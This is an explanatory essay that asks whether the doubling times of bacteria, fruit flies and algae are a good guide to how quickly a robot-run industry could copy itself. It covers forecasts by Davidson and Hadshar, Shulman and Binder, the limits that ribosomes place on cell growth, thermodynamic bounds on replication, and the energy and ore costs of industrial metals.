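# Why the Speed of Biological Replication May Not Carry Over to Machines

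## Why do forecasters compare machines with living things?

A system self-replicates when it makes a working copy of itself from materials in its surroundings. Bacteria, plants and animals all do this, some very quickly. No single machine does it in full, but industry as a whole comes fairly close. Steelworks supply the steel for new steelworks, machine tools cut the parts of other machine tools, and people do the work that the machines cannot. If robots took over that work, industry could expand by copying itself, much as a colony of microbes does, and its growth would no longer depend on the number of workers.

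Some researchers who forecast the effects of advanced artificial intelligence want to know how fast an industry of self-replicating machines could grow. No such industry exists to measure, so they have looked at living things, which already copy themselves. A fruit fly has muscles, sense organs and a small brain, and in good conditions a population of fruit flies doubles in about a day. Whether that rate is a useful guide to how fast factories could multiply depends mostly on chemistry and engineering.

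### Doubling times, and what they leave out

A replicator is any system, living or mechanical, that makes a working copy of itself from inputs. Its doubling time is how long a growing population or stock of them takes to double. Suppose a workshop's ten machines can build ten more in a month, and those twenty can build another twenty the next month. After a year, or twelve doublings, the workshop has 10 × 2¹² = 40,960 machines. If each doubling took three months instead, it would have 160. Forecasters argue about doubling time so much because a threefold difference in it leads to a 256-fold difference in the number of machines after a year.

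A stock that starts at N₀ and doubles every T days reaches N₀ × 2^(t/T) after t days. Growth at a continuous rate r gives the same curve, with T = ln 2 / r, or about 0.69 / r. For example, a stock growing at 5 per cent a year doubles in about 14 years.

Two replicators with the same doubling time may do very different amounts of the work themselves. One difference is in their feedstock, the material a replicator takes in, which may be refined (sugar, finished parts) or raw (carbon dioxide, ore). With refined feedstock, somebody or something else has already done part of the work. Another difference is in closure, the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a replicating system can supply for itself. If the ten machines in the workshop can make everything in a new machine except the computer chips, closure is incomplete, and the workshop can double only as often as somebody delivers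 chips.

### The one-year robot and the one-day fly

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) give a detailed version of the comparison in *The Industrial Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought. They describe a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories, and they try to estimate how fast it would run at the start and how fast it could eventually become. They call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

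For the starting speed, they assume today's physical technology, directed by cheap and plentiful AI systems. One of their estimates starts from American manufacturing in 2022, which produced about $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of physical capital it used. If all that output were new plant, the capital stock would take about two years to reproduce its own value. (If every new factory started work immediately, compounding would shorten this to about 1.4 years, since 5.4 / 2.6 × ln 2 ≈ 1.44.) They guess that superhuman management might cut the two years by a factor of two to four. Slow construction and the cost of human labour would lengthen it, though they expect round-the-clock operation to more than offset the labour cost. Their overall estimate is that the stock would at first take a year or less to reproduce itself.

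Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as productively as the average person, might do $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a price of about $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. They then raise this estimate to one or two years for two reasons. The price of a robot today covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. New factories also take a year or two to build, and a five-month doubling would require building them in weeks. Savings on human brainwork bring the estimate back down to about one year.

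They trust this second calculation less than the first, and they end the appendix with a looser overall estimate of "a few years, rather than months or decades". By comparison, the world's actual stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, separately calculated that doubling would also take roughly a year, according to *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, a Forethought podcast episode about his work.

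The eventual speed at which robots could double is harder to estimate because nobody has designed the machines yet, so Davidson and Hadshar turn to biology. They note that some bacteria double in hours, fruit fly populations can double in days, and rats in good conditions need about six weeks, a figure from an Indian school biology textbook. Each organism in this series doubles more slowly than the last but can do more. *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025) gives a much shorter time for bacteria, putting the fastest self-replication of a cell at about 500 seconds, a little over eight minutes. Davidson and Hadshar conclude from their examples that days or weeks would be a reasonable upper bound on how fast robots might one day double, though other writers deny that biology sets a ceiling.

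The fruit fly figure comes from a calculation in a footnote. At 29 °C, a fly takes seven days to grow from egg to adult and lives for around forty days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day from the day she matures. If a population starts with one adult male and one adult female, and she lays 100 eggs immediately and another 100 a day later, the first batch reaches adulthood on day seven and the second on day eight. Including the parents, there are then 202 adults. The population has grown by a factor of 101 in eight days, so its doubling time is 8 / log₂ 101, or about 1.2 days.

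Davidson and Hadshar round this to one day. The rounding is reasonable because the figure settles at about 1.05 days if the same assumptions hold over many generations, with each new female laying eggs in turn.

The calculation makes several unrealistic assumptions, hence the word "naively" in the footnote. It assumes that every female lays the maximum number of eggs, every egg becomes an adult, no fly dies, and the flies don't get in each other's way. It also assumes unlimited prepared food. A laboratory fly builds all of its own parts, but it is fed a mash of things like yeast, sugar and cornmeal, so other organisms have already captured the energy and made most of the complicated molecules. The growth also couldn't last. At about a milligram per fly, a population doubling every 1.2 days would outweigh the Earth in roughly four months.

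This matters less here than it sounds, because a growth rate needs to hold only for a while to show that it is possible. A slower estimate also supports much the same conclusion. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, made the comparison a year earlier in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. He said fruit flies could increase a hundredfold over "a matter of weeks". If that means two or three weeks, they double every two or three days, still more than a hundred times faster than the robot with its one-year doubling time.

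| What doubles | Doubling time | Doublings in a year, if growth never slowed | Where the doubling time comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyanobacteria (microbes that live on sunlight) | 12 hours | 730 | Shulman, speaking to 80,000 Hours |
| Fruit flies | 1.2 days | about 300 | the sum by Davidson and Hadshar |
| Duckweed (a small floating plant) | a couple of days | about 180 | Shulman, speaking to 80,000 Hours |
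| Rats | about 6 weeks | about 9 | Davidson and Hadshar |
| Robots, with present technology and AI control | about 1 year | 1 | estimate by Davidson and Hadshar |
| The world's robots, latest actual doubling | 6 years | one-sixth | Davidson and Hadshar |

Besides biology, Davidson and Hadshar support their forecast of very fast doubling with experience curves, the tendency of a product to get cheaper as its makers produce more of it. They estimate that the Earth's sunlight could power about 10¹⁴ humanoid robots, a billion times the number manufacturers have built so far, and ask how much easier robots would become to make as production grew to that number. A cautious extrapolation cuts the doubling time from a year to a few days, a moderate one to a few hours, and an aggressive one to less than a second.

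The method can give answers as far apart as a few days and less than a second, so it does not narrow the estimate much. The paper also notes that it leaves out factories and infrastructure, which may improve more slowly than robots do. The argument therefore relies on the organisms, which are the only part of it that anyone has observed.

### Existence and transfer

The biological figures could support either of two claims, which are easy to confuse. The first is an existence proof that matter can copy itself this fast. No law of physics prevents a physical object with moving parts and a control system from giving rise to another within days, because flies do it. Shulman makes a similar point when he tells 80,000 Hours that such doubling is "physically possible" for bodies, manipulators and computing systems. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It,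 uses the phrase "existence proof". Its main example is algae, which it describes as solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre wide that double in less than a day.

The other is the transfer claim that machines able to run an industry can also copy themselves about this fast. This is a much stronger claim, because it requires that a machine can do its job without giving up whatever makes a fly or an alga replicate quickly. The same web page mentions that birds encouraged inventors to try to build flying machines. Bird flight was proof that something heavier than air can fly, but it gave no indication of how long it takes to build an airliner.

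In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder notes that the fastest microalgae double every couple of hours, and he takes this to show that replication much faster than today's industry is possible. But he doubts that this speed would carry over to machines, because algae cannot generate electricity, hold a stable large structure or move energy over long distances. In his view, "nothing algae-like could power a real economy".

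Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge this gap in several of their own caveats. Their replicators would have to be complex enough to produce, directly or through other machines, every machine in a modern economy. Bacteria may be too simple for that. Fruit flies have brains, but they are weak and cannot follow arbitrary instructions. A computer chip can run any program translated into its code, but no such code exists for a fly. Davidson and Hadshar include rats as the more conservative example.

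The speedup the transfer claim requires therefore depends heavily on the organism. The one-year robot would have to become about nine times faster to match rats, 300 times faster to match flies, and more than 4,000 times faster to match a microbe that doubles every two hours.

They suggest two ways around the problem. The small replicators might have something like instincts that make them stop breeding under certain conditions and start building more complex machines, or they might follow instructions from AI systems. Either might allow replicators that breed quickly to build quickly too. But building the machines also takes time, which a fly's doubling time doesn't include.

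Forecasters have in mind a whole array of machines in a set of factories, making parts for one another and together able to reproduce the set, rather than a single robot that copies itself. The whole industry would then have to double, including its mines and power supply. A fair comparison would be with flies together with whatever grows and prepares their food.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman for 80,000 Hours, raised a similar doubt. Bigger and more complicated organisms generally double more slowly, so an economy that has to make computer chips out of many different materials might need years rather than months. Shulman agreed that the trend is real but attributed much of it to food. A wild chicken spends its energy walking around looking for food, whereas farm breeds with unlimited feed grow far larger than their wild relatives in about six weeks. Young humans also spend years learning,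 which AI systems would not have to repeat because a trained system can be copied. This is a fair explanation of why some animals take longer to mature than their bodies require, but it largely leaves Wiblin's point about the many materials in a chip unanswered.

Living things and machines differ physically in several ways that may affect how fast they can replicate. Living things consist mostly of a few common elements, while machines need metals and silicon extracted from ores. Cells do their chemistry at mild temperatures, but smelters and kilns run at many hundreds of degrees. Many machine parts must closely match their specified dimensions or the machine will not run. These parts come from many different factories and must then be assembled, whereas an organism grows in one piece. The fastest replicators in nature are also tiny, while industrial machines are much larger.

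These differences count against the transfer claim only to the extent that they lengthen the doubling time, which they can do by adding work or waiting. If a step makes up a share s of the work of making a copy, and a difference makes that step k times as laborious, the doubling time grows by a factor of 1 + s(k − 1), provided nothing else changes. A step that was a tenth of the work and became five times as laborious would therefore lengthen each doubling by 40 per cent. The effect of waiting depends on how long the doubling time already is. If a casting needs a day to cool and nothing else can go on in the meantime, that day adds about 0.3 per cent to a doubling time of one year and more than 80 per cent to a doubling time of 1.2 days.

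## How does a living cell copy itself in minutes or hours?

*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium, is about two thousandths of a millimetre long, and in warm broth it divides every 20 minutes. In that time it takes in enough food to double its mass, builds a second set of everything inside it, including protein made of about a billion amino acids, and splits in two. Each ribosome, the machine that builds protein, adds only about 20 amino acids a second, so most of the cell's speed must come from something other than how fast each ribosome works.

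### From broth to two cells

The food arrives as small molecules dissolved in water, and proteins in the cell's membrane let them in. Enzymes, which are proteins that each speed up a particular chemical reaction, break some of these molecules down for energy and turn others into building blocks. Without enzymes, most chemical bonds would stay intact and very little would happen. Breaking a typical bond takes about 100 times the energy a molecule has from ordinary heat, according to *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?*.

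A cell needs only a small set of building blocks. Proteins need about twenty kinds of amino acid, DNA and RNA each need four kinds of nucleotide, and the membrane and cell wall need some fats and sugars.

Ribosomes then build the proteins. A ribosome is a large cluster of RNA and protein that links amino acids into a chain. A messenger RNA, which is a temporary copy of a gene, specifies the order of the amino acids, so the same ribosome can make different proteins from different messenger RNAs.

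The chain folds into its working shape largely on its own, because its amino acids attract and repel one another and the water around them. Most proteins then need no transport, because water molecules jostle them around until they bump into something they fit. Biologists call this self-assembly, the spontaneous joining of parts through their shapes and surface forces.

When many copies of a structure self-assemble at once, they compete for parts, and a shortage of one protein can delay all of them unless the cell quickly makes more of it. Cells seem to speed up assembly with catalysts. *Resolving Speed and Encoding Bottlenecks in Fast Heteromeric Self-Assembly* (2025) argues that cells produce ribosomes at rates that fit catalyzed assembly better than assembly by chance encounters alone.

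Finally, a ring of proteins tightens around the middle of the cell and pinches it in two. In experiments on bacteria with very few genes, cells without the pinching machinery kept growing, sometimes to 25 times their usual volume, but never divided (Kamal Nahas, *Breaking the Speed Limit on Cell Division*, Asimov Press, 2024).

### Short distances and many builders

A bacterium can rely on drifting to deliver its parts because nothing has far to go. A small molecule crosses a cell a thousandth of a millimetre wide in roughly a millisecond. The time grows with the square of the distance, so drifting one centimetre would take more than a day, which is far too slow for delivering parts in a factory. The trip between neighbouring proteins takes about a hundred-millionth of a second, a figure the physicist Jeremy England uses in *Statistical physics of self-replication* (2013).

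The cell also has many ribosomes making protein at the same time. If *E. coli* had only one ribosome, adding 15 amino acids a second, it would need more than two years to make a billion amino acids' worth of protein. According to Asimov Press, it has between 10,000 and 100,000. With 50,000, the same job takes about 22 minutes. The work can be divided this way because each protein is a separate chain, which a ribosome can build independently of the others.

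Ribosomes also make all the cell's proteins, including the proteins in other ribosomes, as *Gene expression in growing cells* points out. A cell can therefore use the ribosomes it already has to increase its building capacity. Industry has no machine this general. A lathe can cut parts for another lathe, but it can't make the motor, the wiring or the control chip.

### The ribosome's own copying time

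Ribosomes make the protein for new ribosomes, so a cell cannot double faster than its ribosomes do. According to *Costs of ribosomal RNA stabilization affect ribosome composition at maximum growth rate*, the 55 proteins in an *E. coli* ribosome contain about 7,400 amino acids, and a ribosome adds about 21 amino acids a second. A ribosome therefore takes 7,400 / 21 ≈ 352 seconds to copy its own protein, which limits the cell's doubling time to no less than about six minutes.

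Having more ribosomes doesn't shorten this time, since there are then more ribosomes to copy. But if each new ribosome starts work as soon as it is complete, compounding cuts the doubling time to 352 × ln 2 ≈ 244 seconds, or about four minutes. Nahas assumes 7,500 amino acids and a slower rate of 15 a second, which gives about eight minutes before compounding. Yeast ribosomes are larger, with about 12,000 amino acids each according to *The proportional scaling of mRNA and ribosome concentrations controls eukaryotic cell growth* (2025), so at *E. coli*'s speed one would take nearly ten minutes to make.

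This calculation covers only the protein. A bacterial ribosome also contains three strands of RNA, which other enzymes make. *Measurement of the Rates of Synthesis of Three Components of Ribosomes* treats making this RNA as the slower, rate-limiting step in *Mycobacterium fortuitum*.

Real cells take longer than four or six minutes mainly because their ribosomes have to make everything else as well. *A Minimalistic Resource Allocation Model to Explain Ubiquitous Increase in Protein Expression* expresses this as a simple ratio: the time to double is roughly the total protein in the cell divided by the amount its ribosomes can make per second, again with a factor of ln 2 for compounding. In terms of the ribosome's own copying time, this becomes:

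doubling time ≈ 4 minutes / (ribosomes' share of the cell's protein × fraction of ribosomes at work)

If ribosomes make up a fifth of a cell's protein and all of them work at full speed, the cell doubles in 20 minutes. The other four-fifths includes the enzymes that supply the ribosomes with the amino acids and energy they need to make protein.

The formula gives a minimum doubling time, and some cells take much longer. *Vibrio natriegens genome‐scale modeling reveals insights into halophilic adaptations and resource allocation* compares *E. coli* with *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that grows unusually fast. On a simple diet of glucose and salts, the two put almost the same share of their protein into ribosomes and associated machinery, 21 per cent and 22.6 per cent. The formula gives a minimum of 18 or 19 minutes for both, but *V. natriegens* takes about 26 minutes and *E.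 coli* about 56.

The percentages differ from the formula partly because they include proteins that help ribosomes without being part of them. Ribosomes also slow down when amino acids or energy run short, as *An optimal regulation of fluxes dictates microbial growth* describes, and some may be idle. Protein folding may cause delays too. Nahas cites a 2011 estimate that some proteins take as long to fold as an *E. coli* cell takes to divide.

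### Why the genome doesn't hold the cell back

*E. coli* needs about 40 minutes to copy its DNA, which is twice as long as it takes to divide. Copying starts at one point on its circular chromosome, and two sets of enzymes move in opposite directions from there, each at about 1,000 bases a second. The genome has about 4.6 million bases, so the two sets meet on the far side after about 38 minutes.

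A cell can start new rounds of DNA copying before earlier ones have finished. Once enzymes have copied the starting point on the DNA, the cell has two starting points, and a new round can begin at each. According to Nahas, a fast-growing cell can have up to a dozen rounds under way at once. Each new cell therefore begins life with the DNA for its own daughters already being copied.

Overlapping works here because a partly copied chromosome can already be copied. Few manufactured things are useful before they are finished. A half-built lathe, for example, can't cut metal. There are other ways to make up for a long build time. Fruit flies, for instance, grow slowly but lay many eggs at once.

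Experiments with altered genomes also suggest that DNA copying is not the main limit in bacteria. When researchers at Yonsei University gave a slow strain of *E. coli* two extra starting points for DNA copying, its doubling time fell only from an hour to 56 minutes. Another group cut the genome of a *Mycoplasma* bacterium to half its size, and the latest version doubles more slowly than the earlier ones. The second experiment is harder to interpret, since some of the missing genes probably helped the cell grow.

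### How much of the speed comes from the food

The 20-minute figure for *E. coli* is for cells in rich broth, which contains ready-made amino acids and other complex molecules. The same species can also grow on minimal food, usually one sugar plus some salts, but then it has to make its own amino acids. On both diets it is a heterotroph, an organism that feeds on organic matter made by others. Autotrophs build themselves from simple inorganic matter, such as carbon dioxide, and are the closest biological equivalent of an industry that starts from ore.

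| Organism | Food | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| *V. natriegens* (heterotroph) | rich broth | 9.4 minutes | Asimov Press |
| *E. coli* (heterotroph) | rich broth | 20 minutes | Asimov Press |
| *V. natriegens* (heterotroph) | glucose and salts | about 26 minutes | *Vibrio natriegens genome‐scale modeling* |
| *E. coli* (heterotroph) | glucose and salts | about 56 minutes | *Vibrio natriegens genome‐scale modeling* |
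| Fastest microalgae (autotrophs) | light, carbon dioxide, salts | a couple of hours | Binder |
| Cyanobacteria (autotrophs) | light, carbon dioxide, salts | 12 hours | Shulman |
| Duckweed (autotroph) | light, carbon dioxide, salts | a couple of days | Shulman |
| Ammonia-oxidising archaea (autotrophs) | ammonia for energy, carbon dioxide | a day to several months | *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* |

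Binder and Shulman quoted round numbers while discussing industrial growth, so their figures are less precise than the laboratory values above them. Asimov Press also mentions a gut pathogen, *Clostridium perfringens*, that doubles in about six minutes. If its ribosomes built protein at the same speed as *E. coli*'s, about two-thirds of its protein would have to be ribosomes, so the figure calls for some caution.

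The two species that appear twice give the clearest evidence of how food affects doubling time. Each takes about 2.8 times as long to double on glucose and salts as on broth. Comparing autotrophs with heterotrophs gives rougher evidence, because the species differ in much more than their food. The fastest microalgae take about 13 times as long as *V. natriegens* on broth, and Shulman's cyanobacteria about 77 times as long. If an industry that digs up its own raw materials should be compared with an autotroph, the fastest biological doubling time is a couple of hours rather than ten minutes, which is still far shorter than the robot's one year.

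Poor food slows growth partly because a cell has to build the equipment to process it. In an extreme example, the bacterium *Klebsiella oxytoca* takes nitrogen from the air when it has no easier supply. *Resource Allocation During the Transition to Diazotrophy in Klebsiella oxytoca* estimates that the machinery for doing this makes up about half of the cell's protein. Nearly half of its working ribosomes would be making that machinery. The bacterium then doubles in about seven to ten hours, although the cool 25 °C growth temperature also slowed it down.

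When energy is plentiful, a process can use far more of it without taking proportionally longer. *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* estimates that a cell on minimal food must form about ten times as many new chemical bonds per atom as a cell on rich food, and so needs about ten times as much energy for each gram of growth. Yet *E. coli* and *V. natriegens* grow less than three times slower on minimal food.

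Scarce energy can also limit how fast a cell copies itself. The same paper estimates doubling time by dividing the energy a cell needs by the rate at which it can collect fuel molecules from the surrounding water. This gives 42 days for microbes whose fuel is present at about a billionth of a mole per litre, and between one and 100 years for bacteria deep in the ocean crust, where the fuel is up to a thousand times scarcer. These organisms are slow mostly because they lack energy, so they are a poor guide to how long building from raw materials takes when power is abundant.

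### Does physics set a minimum?

Two lines of work have tried to derive limits on replication from basic physics. England asked how much heat a bacterium has to release when it copies itself. He started from the fact that two bacteria are extremely unlikely to turn back into one bacterium and some broth, although the laws of motion allow it. The more unlikely the reverse of a process is, the more entropy (roughly, disorder) the process must create. Cells create much of this entropy by giving off heat.

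For a simple replicator, his result is:

entropy produced per copy ≥ ln(g / δ)

Here g is the rate at which each replicator makes copies, and δ is the rate at which each one turns back into its original ingredients.

Nobody can measure δ for a bacterium, so England assumed that a cell is less likely to turn back into food than to have all its peptide bonds, the links between amino acids, break at about the same time. He took *E. coli* to have 1.6 billion of these bonds, each lasting about 600 years in water, and to divide in 20 minutes. These figures give a minimum heat of about 42 kT per bond, where kT is the typical energy of a molecule's thermal motion, or 6.7 × 10¹⁰ kT for the whole cell. The measured heat is about 220 kT per bond, less than six times the minimum. The estimate is sensitive to how one models the breakdown. In the 2012 preprint, England had calculated a higher minimum,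 and the measured heat was less than three times that.

England wrote that, as far as thermodynamics is concerned, *E. coli* might grow dramatically faster while giving off the same heat. He expected the speeds of its slowest reactions to limit its growth much more than thermodynamics does.

Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, goes further and argues that the formula does not limit these rates at all. A molecule that speeds up its own formation must also speed up the reverse reaction. Reversal then happens when two copies meet, so the rate per copy rises as copies become more common, whereas England's formula requires a fixed rate per copy. Cells do die at a roughly fixed rate, but they turn into debris rather than back into food, and no general law ties the speed of this separate process to the speed of replication. When Kolchinsky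 puts *E. coli*'s death rate, about 5 in 10,000 per generation, into the formula, the minimum heat for copying a whole bacterium falls to 7.6 kT, which is less than the heat released by splitting a single molecule of ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy.

The dispute matters for machines because England also concluded that more durable replicators must release more energy to copy themselves at a given speed. He calculated that a self-copying RNA molecule with a doubling time of one hour must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction supplies about 10. DNA lasts much longer, so it would have to release 16, more than the same reaction can supply. If this held generally, long-lasting machines would also need to release more energy to copy themselves quickly. But Kolchinsky points out that England used the rate at which water breaks RNA, about once in four years per link,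 while the true reverse of copying is a different reaction that can take as little as a minute per link. The RNA example therefore doesn't show that durable replicators in general must release more energy.

The underlying relation between heat and irreversibility has stronger support. Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, rederived it by another method and considered its physical basis serious. Kolchinsky also accepts the general framework.

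The other approach aims directly at speed. Pankaj Mehta and Jané Kondev, in *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?*, estimate the minimum doubling time of a replicator made by chemistry. They assume the fastest possible arrangement, in which every protein builds a copy of itself, and take the 7,400 or so bonds in a ribosome's proteins as the amount of work. The time is then:

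minimum doubling time = number of bonds / (collisions per second × e^(−ΔE/kT))

The number of collisions depends on how fast molecules drift through water, and Mehta and Kondev put it at about 2 billion a second for amino acids in a cell. Most collisions don't form a bond, because the molecules need enough energy to get over a barrier, ΔE. They estimate the barrier by treating a bond as a spring that has to stretch or shrink by 30 to 50 per cent, which gives 0.4 to 1.1 electronvolts (a unit of energy suited to single molecules).

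The minimum doubling time depends enormously on where in this range the barrier lies. At 0.4 electronvolts it is about 10 seconds, and at 0.5 it is 480 seconds, close to that of the fastest bacteria. At 1 electronvolt it is about 10¹¹ seconds, or some 3,000 years. The match at 0.5 is therefore weak evidence for the theory, especially as the paper's supplement gives a barrier of 0.6 to 0.8 electronvolts for the bonds that ribosomes actually make. With those values, the formula gives a minimum between about six hours and a little over a year, but bacteria can double faster than that.

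Mehta and Kondev acknowledge that this sensitivity makes precise prediction difficult. Their calculation explains why chemical replication might take minutes rather than microseconds, but the ribosome calculation is a better guide to the limit for known cells. Their calculation also assumes a replicator that forms its parts bond by bond in water, so it gives no minimum replication time for a machine that bolts together larger pieces.

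## Does it matter that life uses common elements and machines use ores?

*Elemental composition*, an entry in BioNumbers, a Harvard database of biological measurements, lists an *E. coli* cell as about 47 per cent carbon, 23 per cent oxygen, 14 per cent nitrogen and 6 per cent hydrogen by dry weight. It lists the remaining 10 per cent as phosphorus and sulphur. Another BioNumbers entry, *Total mass and elemental composition*, gives 15 to 17 per cent for a longer list of minor elements that includes potassium, magnesium and calcium. A cell can get all of these elements from air and water, though some are present only in small amounts.

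Cells also need metals, but only in very small amounts. Manganese, cobalt, copper, zinc and molybdenum together make up 0.3 per cent of *E. coli*'s dry weight, according to BioNumbers. KnowledgeDoor's *Element Abundances in Bacteria* lists aluminium, silicon, iron and copper, the main metals in machines, at between 150 and 210 parts per million each, or about 0.02 per cent. The amounts in that list add up to more than 110 per cent, so they are only a rough guide.

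An industrial robot is mostly steel, cast iron and aluminium. Its motors have copper windings, and their magnets often contain neodymium, a rare-earth metal. Its control chips are silicon. A mobile robot also needs a battery, which usually contains lithium and graphite, and often nickel and cobalt.

The factories needed to make the robot use yet another mix of materials. With an AI model's help, Binder designed a stripped-down aluminium-smelting cell to last one year. It weighs about 200 tonnes, of which 43 per cent is concrete, 22 per cent graphite, 13 per cent steel, 12 per cent firebrick and only 2 per cent aluminium.

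### Food, air and rock

A commenter on the web forum LessWrong, replying to Forethought's forecast, ranked feedstocks by how hard they are to use. Existing biomass is the easiest because it comes ready-made and carries its own energy. The elements in air and water come next, mainly carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and hydrogen, along with dissolved salts. Elements locked in rock are the hardest. Heterotrophs live on biomass and autotrophs on air and water, while industry gets most of its metals from rock.

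The commenter estimated that biomass requires a few megajoules of energy per kilogram and air and water require tens of megajoules, and argued that rock requires roughly ten times more again. Biomass would also run out first. The commenter estimated that Earth has about a trillion tonnes of it, and everything people have built already weighs about 1.1 trillion tonnes. An industry that used biomass as its raw material could therefore duplicate today's buildings, roads and machines about once.

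Rock is harder to use than dissolved food because the atoms in a solid stay where they are, while dissolved food drifts to a cell. A mine has to blast the rock loose and haul it to a mill, which crushes and grinds it until grains of the useful mineral separate from the rest. For most metals other than iron, this means grinding the rock to particles a few hundredths of a millimetre across.

A copper plant then usually mixes the powder with water and chemicals and blows air through it. The copper minerals stick to the bubbles and float to the top, and a smelter and a refinery turn them into metal. Algae avoid these steps because their carbon comes as a gas. The commenter points out that they would otherwise have to extract it from carbonate rock.

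### Energy per kilogram

A material's embodied energy is the energy spent to produce it, usually given per kilogram. The Gibbs floor is the minimum energy thermodynamically required to make the material from its natural feedstock, however good the equipment.

Iron's most common ore, for example, is hematite (Fe₂O₃), a compound of iron and oxygen. Splitting one mole of hematite into its elements takes at least 742 kilojoules and yields 112 grams of iron. The minimum is therefore 742 / 112 ≈ 6.6 kilojoules per gram of iron, or 6.6 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram.

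The same method works for a bacterium. BioNumbers gives the composition of *E. coli* as CH₁.₇₇O₀.₄₉N₀.₂₄, which means 1.77 hydrogen atoms, 0.49 oxygen atoms and 0.24 nitrogen atoms for each carbon atom. The amount containing one mole of carbon weighs 25.0 grams. For average biomass, burning that amount releases 541.2 kilojoules of Gibbs energy, the kind that can do useful work. Making it from carbon dioxide, water and a source of nitrogen must take at least as much:

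minimum energy for dry biomass ≈ 541.2 / 25.0 ≈ 21.6 MJ per kilogram

The formula leaves out phosphorus and other minor elements, but starting from the measured 47 per cent carbon gives nearly the same result, about 21 MJ. The form of the nitrogen changes the result by a few megajoules. A living cell is about 70 per cent water, according to BioNumbers, and the water needs almost no energy to make. The minimum per kilogram of living cell is therefore about 0.3 × 21.6 ≈ 6.5 MJ.

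| Material | Embodied energy now (MJ/kg) | Gibbs floor (MJ/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | 13 | 6.6 |
| Copper | 37 | below zero |
| Silicon switching devices | 66 | 8 |
| Aluminium | 76 | 29 |
| Dry bacteria, from carbon dioxide and water | see below | 21.6 |
| Living bacteria, including their water | see below | 6.5 |

The figures for industrial materials come from Binder. Copper's minimum energy requirement is negative because its main ores contain sulphur, and converting the sulphur to sulphuric acid releases more energy than separating the copper requires.

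By this measure, biomass takes a lot of energy to make. The minimum for a kilogram of dry bacteria is more than three times the minimum for steel, and well above what steelworks actually use. Aluminium has a higher minimum than biomass, but only by about a third. Like an ironworks, an alga starts with an element combined with oxygen and has to remove the oxygen.

Real organisms also use much more than the minimum energy. Crop plants typically store around 1 per cent of the sunlight that falls on them, so a kilogram of dry crop takes roughly 2,000 MJ of sunlight. A 20 per cent efficient solar panel would turn the same sunlight into more than 400 MJ of electricity, about the energy industry uses to make five kilograms of aluminium. Algae can be more efficient than crops, but low energy use clearly isn't the reason life grows quickly.

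The commenter's extra factor of ten for rock is therefore too high for many materials. Suppose a robot is 60 per cent steel, 30 per cent aluminium and 10 per cent copper, ignoring its chips and magnets. Producing its materials then takes 0.6 × 13 + 0.3 × 76 + 0.1 × 37 ≈ 34 MJ per kilogram. This is 1.6 times the minimum for dry bacteria and about five times the minimum for living ones. Some metals take far more energy. Binder gives 135 MJ per kilogram for the nickel mesh in one of his battery designs, but the design needs only a little of it.

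Whether to count the water depends on what one wants to compare. Water makes up most of a cell's weight and volume, and the cell's chemistry depends on it, so it is an advantage that water takes almost no energy to obtain. Counting it lowers the cell's energy per kilogram by a factor of about three. Concrete is a partial equivalent for factories. It makes up 43 per cent of the weight of Binder's smelting cell but less than 3 per cent of its embodied energy.

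Better technology could narrow the remaining gap, but not by much for the main metals. Binder notes that the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the Gibbs floor, and that decades of engineering have barely changed this ratio. Some of the larger gap in the table arises because the databases' energy figures include the fuel that power stations burn to make electricity, much of which escapes as heat.

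### From energy to time

How long it takes to supply this energy depends on how much power each kilogram of the replicator has available:

time to supply the energy ≈ embodied energy per kilogram / power per kilogram

Cyanobacteria that double every 12 hours must store energy at a rate of at least 350 watts per kilogram of dry weight (21.6 million joules × 0.69 / 43,200 seconds). Human industry uses far less power for its weight. The world uses about 18 trillion watts. Divided among the 1.1 trillion tonnes of things people have built, this comes to about 0.016 watts per kilogram.

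The cyanobacteria therefore have more than 20,000 times as much power per kilogram as the things people have built. Much of that mass is gravel and concrete in roads and buildings, which a fast-growing industry could largely do without, so the gap for machines alone would be smaller. But the minimum energy needed to make a kilogram of a robot's materials is only 1.6 times that for a kilogram of dry bacteria, so this energy can explain only a small part of the difference in speed.

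### The cost of dilution

Average energy figures don't show how much metals differ in the amount of rock that must be mined to produce them. If an ore is 0.5 per cent copper, a mine must dig up 200 tonnes of it for each tonne of metal, even if the plant recovers all the copper. *Rock-to-Metal Ratio* (Nassar, Lederer and colleagues, 2022) also counts the waste rock that mines remove to reach the ore. It uses data from mines around the world, mostly for 2018, and where a mine produced several metals, it divides the rock among them by revenue. On this measure, copper requires about 510 tonnes of rock per tonne of metal, compared with about 10 for iron and 7 for aluminium. Scarcer elements can require much more. Our World in Data's *Rock-to-metal ratios of mined materials* lists 1,634 tonnes for lithium and 2,231 for tin.

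The ratio varies greatly even for a single metal. Nassar and colleagues found that individual copper operations ranged from about 2 to 17,000 tonnes of rock per tonne of copper. Ore grade, the share of metal in the ore, explained most of the variation in their data. Ore grade depends partly on how much natural processes have concentrated the metal. Miners can use iron and aluminium deposits only one to ten times as rich as the average crustal rock, but they need gold and platinum deposits 100 to 1,000 times as rich.

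Processing a tonne of copper ore takes little energy, but producing a tonne of copper can take hundreds of tonnes of ore. A Chilean plant that crushes, grinds and floats the ore uses about 80 MJ of electricity per tonne, according to AT Minerals' *Energy efficiency • Energy intensity in copper and gold mining*, a trade article with data up to 2016. That is about 22 kilowatt-hours, roughly what a household uses in a day or two. At 200 tonnes of ore per tonne of copper, it adds up to 16 MJ per kilogram of metal, more than the total embodied energy of steel.

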